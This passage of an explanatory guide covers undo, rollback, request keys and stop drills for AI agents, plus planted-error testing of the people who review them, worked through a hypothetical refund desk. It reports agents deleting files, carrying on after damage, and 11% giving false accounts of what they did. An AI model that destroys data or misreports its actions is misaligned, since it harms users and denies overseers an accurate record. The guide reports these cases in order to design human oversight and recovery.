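| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on as if nothing had happened; 21% acknowledged the harm; 11% gave a false account |

The 40% consists of 23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss, such as work not yet saved in version control. This figure does not measure the risk of an ordinary session, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they reversed in a minute. Some cases also involved leaked passwords, and restoring a backup cannot undo a leak.

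The 68% figure is a reason not to rely on agents to start a recovery. An agent that has not noticed the damage may also build more work on top of it, so software outside the agent has to detect the change.

Version control would not have covered many of these cases. In 42% of them, the harm reached files outside the project, which tools such as Git do not normally track. Git also skips files the user has set it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

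### A file system that waits for the user

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages every change an agent makes. The agent sees the files with its edits applied, but the original files stay unchanged until the user commits the edits, which the agent cannot do itself.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again. The abandoned versions remain available, so the agent can undo a mistaken return and the user can see what went wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the file system can prompt the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

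Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted two documents and rewrote two source files. Without being told to look for damage, Claude Code running on YoloFS saw the list of changes, went back, read the script and identified it as destructive.

With YoloFS, Claude Code corrected the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. For example, it accepted a deployment script copying the source code to a new folder and then deleting the original. Those changes were still in staging, so the user could reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user first.

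On 112 routine file tasks, the success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of times the user had to step in fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

These results are encouraging for work on files, but the 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each. A user can easily read a list of four changed files, but a long session might change thousands. The experiment also did not test whether people would have rejected the three remaining changes. A user who commits everything at the end without reading it gets little protection from staging. YoloFS does not cover changes that an agent makes through a remote database or a payment service.

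### Rewind functions in coding tools

Several coding tools already offer a simpler kind of undo. Anthropic added a rewind function to Claude Code in September 2025. It saves the state of the code before each edit and lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. Google's Gemini CLI can save a copy of the project before one of its editing tools changes a file.

Both functions were designed to undo the tools' own edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewind did not track files changed by shell commands, so it could not undo a deletion made with `rm`. Rewind also did not normally capture manual changes, and it was no substitute for version control. Neither function could recall a sent email or restore a remote database.

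The gap for shell commands matters because agents use them often. In 77 of the 290 reports, protections on a product's built-in file tools did not apply to the shell. Before relying on a rewind button, a team can create a scratch folder, have the agent delete a file in it with a shell command, and check whether the button restores it.

Restoring only the conversation can also be confusing, because the agent has no record of its later edits but the edited files remain. Restoring the files too keeps the two consistent, as long as nothing else has changed the files in the meantime.

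### Research systems for undo

Researchers have tried to extend undo beyond files. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that people judge an agent's actions by their results, which are often easier to check than the code that produced them. This is safe only if people can reverse a bad result or limit the damage in advance.

GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. It can keep the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees that the change can be fully undone but is slower and may keep other users waiting. Or it can apply the change and have a language model write a reverse operation. This lets other work continue, but the model may get it wrong, so GoEX first tests the operation on a small imitation of the database. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the agent's permissions instead, for example by letting it read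 email but not send it. Patil and colleagues describe a design and do not measure how often the generated operations work.

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested automatic undo on agents that repair cloud systems. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system and calculates a severity score from its alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, STRATUS reverses the changes and the agent can try something else. Otherwise, the changes stay.

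The score may rise temporarily. In one of the paper's examples, emptying a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it settles at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to its earlier state, with a score of 15. STRATUS refuses any action it cannot undo or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

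On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents. Its guarantee depends on an exact undo and on only one agent making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is difficult when an application has its own state or deals with outside services. A further problem for the refund desk is that a wrong refund triggers no alert, so the score would stay the same and the payment would stand.

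*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with work that others have already relied on. In one example, an assistant collects possible meeting times and then sends invitations. If the list of times turns out to be wrong, software can easily return to the point before the assistant made it. But the invitations have gone out, and the new list may not include the time they mention.

DART restores a checkpoint only if no committed later work used the result and no irreversible action prevents it. In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, it allowed 35 and blocked 12. None of the 35 was unsafe, and the auditors judged that none of the 12 blocks was a mistake. When later work mattered, DART typically repeated one or two steps, compared with 16 to 29 when the whole task was restarted.

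This recovery method requires an error that the software can detect, such as a failed call or a missing input, and people must have specified in advance which results each stage uses. It does not look for silent mistakes. If it blocks a local rollback, it reruns the whole task, which could send a second set of invitations unless something prevents the repeat.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. According to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and only one study covers applications in production.

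### Resuming without paying twice

A restart can cause a new error even if the original work was correct. Suppose the refund agent sends a $60 payment and the harness crashes before it saves the result. The latest checkpoint still lists the payment as unsent. When the run resumes, the agent pays again, and the customer receives $120 in total.

Saving the checkpoint at a different moment does not solve this. If the harness records the payment as sent and then crashes before sending it, the customer gets nothing. The payment and the checkpoint are in separate systems, so one can always succeed without the other.

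A unique request key, which programmers call an *idempotency key*, prevents the repeat:

1. The harness creates a key for the refund, such as "case 412, refund 1", and saves it before the first attempt.
2. It sends the key with the payment instruction.
3. The payment system stores the key together with the result.
4. If the same key arrives again, the payment system returns the stored result and pays nothing.

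The harness has to create the key, because a model might generate a new one after a restart. A restarted model might also produce a different amount. If "case 412, refund 1" is resubmitted with $65 instead of $60, the payment system should reject it and alert a clerk. The payment system must also store keys for longer than a run can pause. If it deletes them after a day, a run that resumes after the weekend can still issue the refund twice.

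Many email services have no such keys. The desk can keep its own list of messages and check it before sending, but a crash just after the email leaves could still cause a duplicate. A second copy of a confirmation is usually harmless, so the desk can accept that risk.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested whether five agent frameworks repeat finished work when they resume. Most tests used simple programs in place of AI models so that the result depended only on the framework. A separate record counted every outside effect.

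| Framework, versions from July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Did not repeat finished work after a pause for approval, but did after a crash |
| CrewAI | Repeated finished steps, although its documentation for checkpoints promised otherwise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated earlier work with one way of pausing, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
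| AutoGen AgentChat | Repeated nothing when it restored a saved state |

CrewAI's saved state looked correct after the repeat, and only the separate record showed that the step had run twice. A refund desk that checked only the framework's own data would therefore miss a double payment that a comparison with the bank's records would reveal.

Khan also found that an approval gate can trigger an action more than once from a single approval. When two processes resumed the same LangGraph run at the same moment, the action ran twice in all ten trials. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times. This could happen if a clerk clicks "approve" twice, or if a web server resends the click after a slow response. Duplicates were possible for about as long as the approved step took to run, so a slow payment leaves more time for one.

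A request key would stop the extra payments, but the log could still show one approval being used several times. Khan built an add-on that lets only the first process claim the approval. In the tests, it blocked the other processes before they did anything.

The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do in practice. The tests cover particular versions, which the developers may since have fixed, and Khan designed both the tests and the add-on. A team can check its own setup by stopping a test run just after a dummy payment, resuming it and counting the payments.

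### Repairing the refund desk

Suppose the faulty update in the replay example matched each request to the wrong order, so that every refund was meant for the wrong customer. When staff stop the desk at noon, three hours after the update, the refunds fall into three groups:

| Where the refunds are | Number | Value | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the hourly cap | 5,640 | $338,400 | Cancel |
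| In the two-hour hold | 240 | $14,400 | Cancel and reverse the ledger entries |
| Paid | 120 | $7,200 | Ask for repayment and mark the ledger entries |

Staff first save a copy of everything as it stands, so they can undo a mistake in the repair. They then use the version labels to cancel the faulty update's unpaid refunds. Afterwards they compare the bank's records with the list of 120, in case a payment went out while they were working.

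Restoring the nine o'clock ledger would cause new errors. If clerks had paid 25 legitimate refunds by hand during the morning, the old ledger would not show them, and those customers could be paid again. It would also omit the 120 wrong payments, even though that money left the account.

Staff should correct the ledger entry by entry. If the agent writes an entry when a payment enters the hold, there are 360 to deal with. Software adds a reversing entry for each of the 240 cancelled payments. The original entries for the other 120 stay, each with a note that the desk paid the money in error and has asked for it back.

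Staff also have to find decisions that relied on the false entries. Perhaps a clerk refused four genuine requests that morning because the orders seemed to have been refunded already. Staff can answer DART's question about later work by searching the log for cases that used one of the 360 entries. They can then reopen those four cases.

The 6,000 original requests still need decisions. The desk returns to the previous version of the agent and works through the backlog under a temporarily higher cap. Each new refund needs a new request key, because if the harness reused "case 412, refund 1", the payment system would return the old result and the right customer would never get the money.

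The 120 people who received money by mistake need a message explaining the error and how to return the $60. Reading their cases first would take most of a day's capacity of 150 cases, but it would avoid sending a second wrong message. If 72 of them repay, the desk recovers $4,320 and loses $2,880. Customers who are still waiting should be told that their request is delayed, but should not be promised a refund until a reliable person or system has decided their case.

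## Testing the controls and changing them over time

The refund desk's repair plan relies on a stop that freezes the queue, a ledger backup that staff can restore and clerks who recognise a wrong refund. Any of these can stop working without anyone noticing. Three tests can expose the problem before the desk needs them:

| Test | What it measures | How often | Result that should change the design |
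|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors: invented cases that the harness blocks whatever the clerk decides | The share of errors that reviewers catch | Two a day | More errors get past the gate than the manager has agreed to accept |
| Timed stop drill | Time from the alarm to the last action; anything still running afterwards | Monthly, and after any change to the queue or tools | A payment leaves after the stop, or the clerk needs someone's help |
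| Full restore from backup | Restoration time; how much recent work is missing | Quarterly, and after any change to the database | The restore misses either recovery target |

These intervals are rules of thumb, but testing only before launch is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance.

### Stop drills and restores

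In a stop drill, a supervisor sets off an alarm at a time the clerk on duty doesn't expect, while dummy payments move through the queue. The supervisor records when the clerk notices the alarm, when the clerk presses stop and when the last dummy payment leaves. Once wrong refunds start coming out of the two-hour hold, the cap lets two through every minute, so a 25-minute delay would let out 50, worth $3,000.

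Most drills can use a test copy of the system, but a copy may not reveal that the stop button fails on a clerk's phone. A ten-minute drill on the live desk delays only about 17 requests. Some drills should be run while the supervisor is away or a helper agent is running. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, recommends that shutting down an agent also shut down any helpers it launched. A drill can check whether this happens.

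In a restore test, someone who did not write the procedure follows it to rebuild the ledger on a separate machine, then compares the result with the bank's records. The hosting company should not help. PocketOS might have learned from such a test that it could not recover its database alone. If the refund desk's restore takes six hours instead of the planned four, the backlog reaches 600 requests instead of 400 and takes three working days to clear instead of two.

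### What airports have learned from planted errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by having the X-ray system insert a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and immediately tells them the result. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

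A study of security screeners compared their scores on planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Overall, screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted images. A planted-error score is therefore better for comparing one period with another than for estimating how many real errors people catch.

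Scores also rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they recognised the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%. The refund desk could base new planted errors on mistakes its AI has made.

Planting errors can also change how people review. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In one experiment, participants missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when only one in ten images contained one.

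In a field experiment, 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous cells in images. One in five of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell, and participants also received feedback on a separate set of test images. When half the test images showed a cancerous cell, instead of one in five, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

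Planted errors may make clerks more careful, but the measured catch rate may not last if the planting stops. Planting two a day would raise the share of wrong cases at the refund gate from 2% to about 4%, while ten a day would raise it to 13% and make the test much less like ordinary work. The harness should show the clerk the answer after each planted case. It should also leave these cases out of the error-rate trigger, because a few good catches could otherwise stop the desk.

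### Fifty planted errors at the refund gate

Suppose the desk plants two errors each working day for five weeks, and reviewers catch 20 of the 50. The catch rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the catch rate, from roughly 26% to 54%.

About 1.6 of the 80 gated refunds each day are wrong. If clerks miss 60% of those, about one wrong large refund still passes each day (range 0.7 to 1.2), at an average cost of $300. The gate then saves about $190 a day, compared with $480 if clerks caught every wrong refund.

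The desk needs to know why clerks miss errors before it can choose between improving the display, sending fewer cases and adding an automated reviewer. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time and resources. The desk could give the same 50 cases to clerks who have not seen them and let them take as long as they like. If they catch 45, the problem is workload or attention. If they catch only 22, the screen probably lacks the information they need.

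The desk could improve the display, for example by putting the customer's photo beside a picture of the product. If a better display raised the catch rate to 60%, the wrong large refunds that get through would fall from 0.96 to 0.64 a day.

**Send fewer cases.** Clerks now stop 0.64 wrong refunds a day. If the desk halved the number of gated cases to 40, these would contain about 0.8 wrong refunds, so clerks would have to catch 80% of them to stop as many as before. (In money terms the bar is a little lower, because the remaining cases are the largest.)

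**The desk could add an automated reviewer** after testing it on the 30 errors that clerks missed. If it catches 15, it would cut wrong large refunds to about one every two days. The test should also include correct refunds, to show how many the reviewer would wrongly block.

At eight cases an hour, workload is probably not the main problem. The desk should start with the display and try the automated reviewer in the meantime. It should then plant another 50 errors, although a test of that size would reveal only a large improvement. Even with a rise from 40% to 60%, the 95% range for the improvement would be about 1 to 39 percentage points.

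Adding clerks and taking a majority vote would lower the catch rate. Epping and colleagues explain that when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If three clerks each have a 40% chance of catching an error, independently of one another, a majority catches it only 35% of the time. Letting either of two clerks block a payment would raise the catch rate to 64%, or less if both tend to miss the same errors.

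The desk should use these results to judge the gate, not individual clerks. At the airport, telling stronger screeners from weaker ones even approximately took roughly 100 planted images per screener. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues' stricter standard required 159 to 324. If four clerks share two planted errors a day, each will take 200 working days to see 100.

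### Evidence that people really approve

Many organisations rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, sets out what evidence a financial institution should have before anyone believes that a person approves an agent's important actions:

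- how long reviewers take to respond
- how often they edit or reject a proposal
- whether the screen shows what the action will affect and its consequences
- how good their decisions are in a checked sample
- how many planted errors they catch, with each one blocked before it can take effect.

If the log shows that people accept proposals by reflex, the draft classifies the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. For example, if clerks at a refund desk approved every payment within four seconds, the desk could not claim that people control its large refunds.

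For agents that work alone until they need help, the draft calls for evidence about the handover instead. This evidence covers whether the agent asked for help at the right moment, how soon someone responded and how long that person took to gain competent control. It also covers what information the person received, whether the state of the work was preserved and what the agent did while it waited. The refund desk can measure most of this in a stop drill by asking a clerk to take over a half-finished case.

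No single measure is enough to show that a clerk is reviewing cases carefully. A clerk can leave a case open for five minutes without reading it, and even a careful clerk rejects few refunds. The draft sets no thresholds for these measures. It leaves open which log patterns show careful review, and whether planted-error tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. The airport study suggests that these tests can, at least for X-ray screening. The draft also calls for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff.

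### When activity outgrows the reviewers

Reid and colleagues call it *oversight saturation* when agents produce more activity than their overseers can examine. Reviewers begin to trust the output too readily, approve by reflex and eventually disengage. They may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. The problem can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through, and adding agents makes it worse.

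The framework recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking signs of strain, such as how long cases wait, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors caught. If the work exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. For instance, if the refund desk's volume doubled, the $200 gate would send staff 160 cases a day. They can carefully examine only 150, so they would fall behind even if they stopped checking the daily sample.

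Reid and colleagues present no new measurements. They base their account of how scrutiny declines on a 1997 paper about people's use of automation and a 2022 literature review, and they do not report how well the recommended limits work. The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer. Code reviewers' rising approval rates are weaker evidence that scrutiny declines, and Turan assumed fatigue in the simulation instead of measuring it.

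### When to loosen and when to tighten

Before loosening a control, the desk should have a record of clean cases and an undo that has worked in a recent test. A case counts as clean only if someone has checked it, and more careful checks make the record stronger evidence.

Suppose 20 of the 80 gated refunds each day are between $200 and $250, and clerks check 150 refunds in that range without finding an error. By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate is probably below 2% if clerks catch every error. If they catch only 40% of errors, the limit is 7.5/*n*, or 5%.

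At a 5% error rate, one of the 20 refunds would be wrong each day. Clerks would have caught it only 40% of the time, so exempting these refunds from the gate would add about $90 a day in losses (0.4 × $225). Clerks could then carefully examine 20 other items a day instead. A manager might reasonably accept that trade if clerks had cancelled queued payments in the last drill.

The desk should loosen one control at a time and keep sampling the exempted cases. Each exemption should expire on a fixed date unless a named manager renews it. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of judging an agent like an apprentice, on evidence that builds up over time. But they note that nobody can penalize an AI or hold it accountable, so a person has to take responsibility for the decision.

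Tightening should be easier. Any clerk on duty should be able to do it, and some changes should trigger it automatically:

| Change | What the desk does |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Gives it 5% of cases and has staff read all of them |
| New tool, such as one that issues store credit | Requires approval for every call until staff have rated it and tested the undo |
| New data source, such as a courier's delivery records | Samples the cases that use it separately |
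| New user group, such as business customers | Starts a separate record for that group |
| Incident | Restores the earlier limits the same day, then adds the error to the planted set |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives two worked examples in which the evidence for an agent expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

### Why a new model needs a new record

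A thousand refunds without an error show how one model performed with particular instructions, tools and customers. A new model may make fewer errors overall but on different kinds of cases. The old model might have struggled with blurred photos, for example, while the new one misreads foreign currencies. Its mistakes may also look more plausible, so the clerks may not catch them at the same rate as the old planted errors.

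Two models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Results from stop drills and restores carry over better, because they mostly test ordinary software and the people who use it. The desk should still repeat the stop drill if the new model can launch helpers or use different tools. It should also lock the model version if the supplier allows it, because an update could otherwise make the record out of date without anyone at the desk knowing.

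### Keeping the skill to take over

Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people, which keeps them involved and counters the loss of skill that comes from only watching. They do not say how many decisions to reserve, and the right number probably depends on how difficult the work is.

The refund desk can do this without extra work. The clerk could decide ten of the 70 cases in the daily sample before seeing the AI's answer. This gives the clerk practice and makes the check on the AI more independent. New clerks should decide more cases this way, because they may never have handled refunds without the AI's help.

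Every few months, the desk should also work for an hour with the AI switched off. About 100 requests would arrive, and staff could decide only about 15 of them carefully. Clearing the other 85 afterwards would take just over four hours under the usual cap. The exercise would show staff that they cannot handle the AI's full workload in an emergency, so they need to agree in advance which requests come first and what to tell the people who have to wait.
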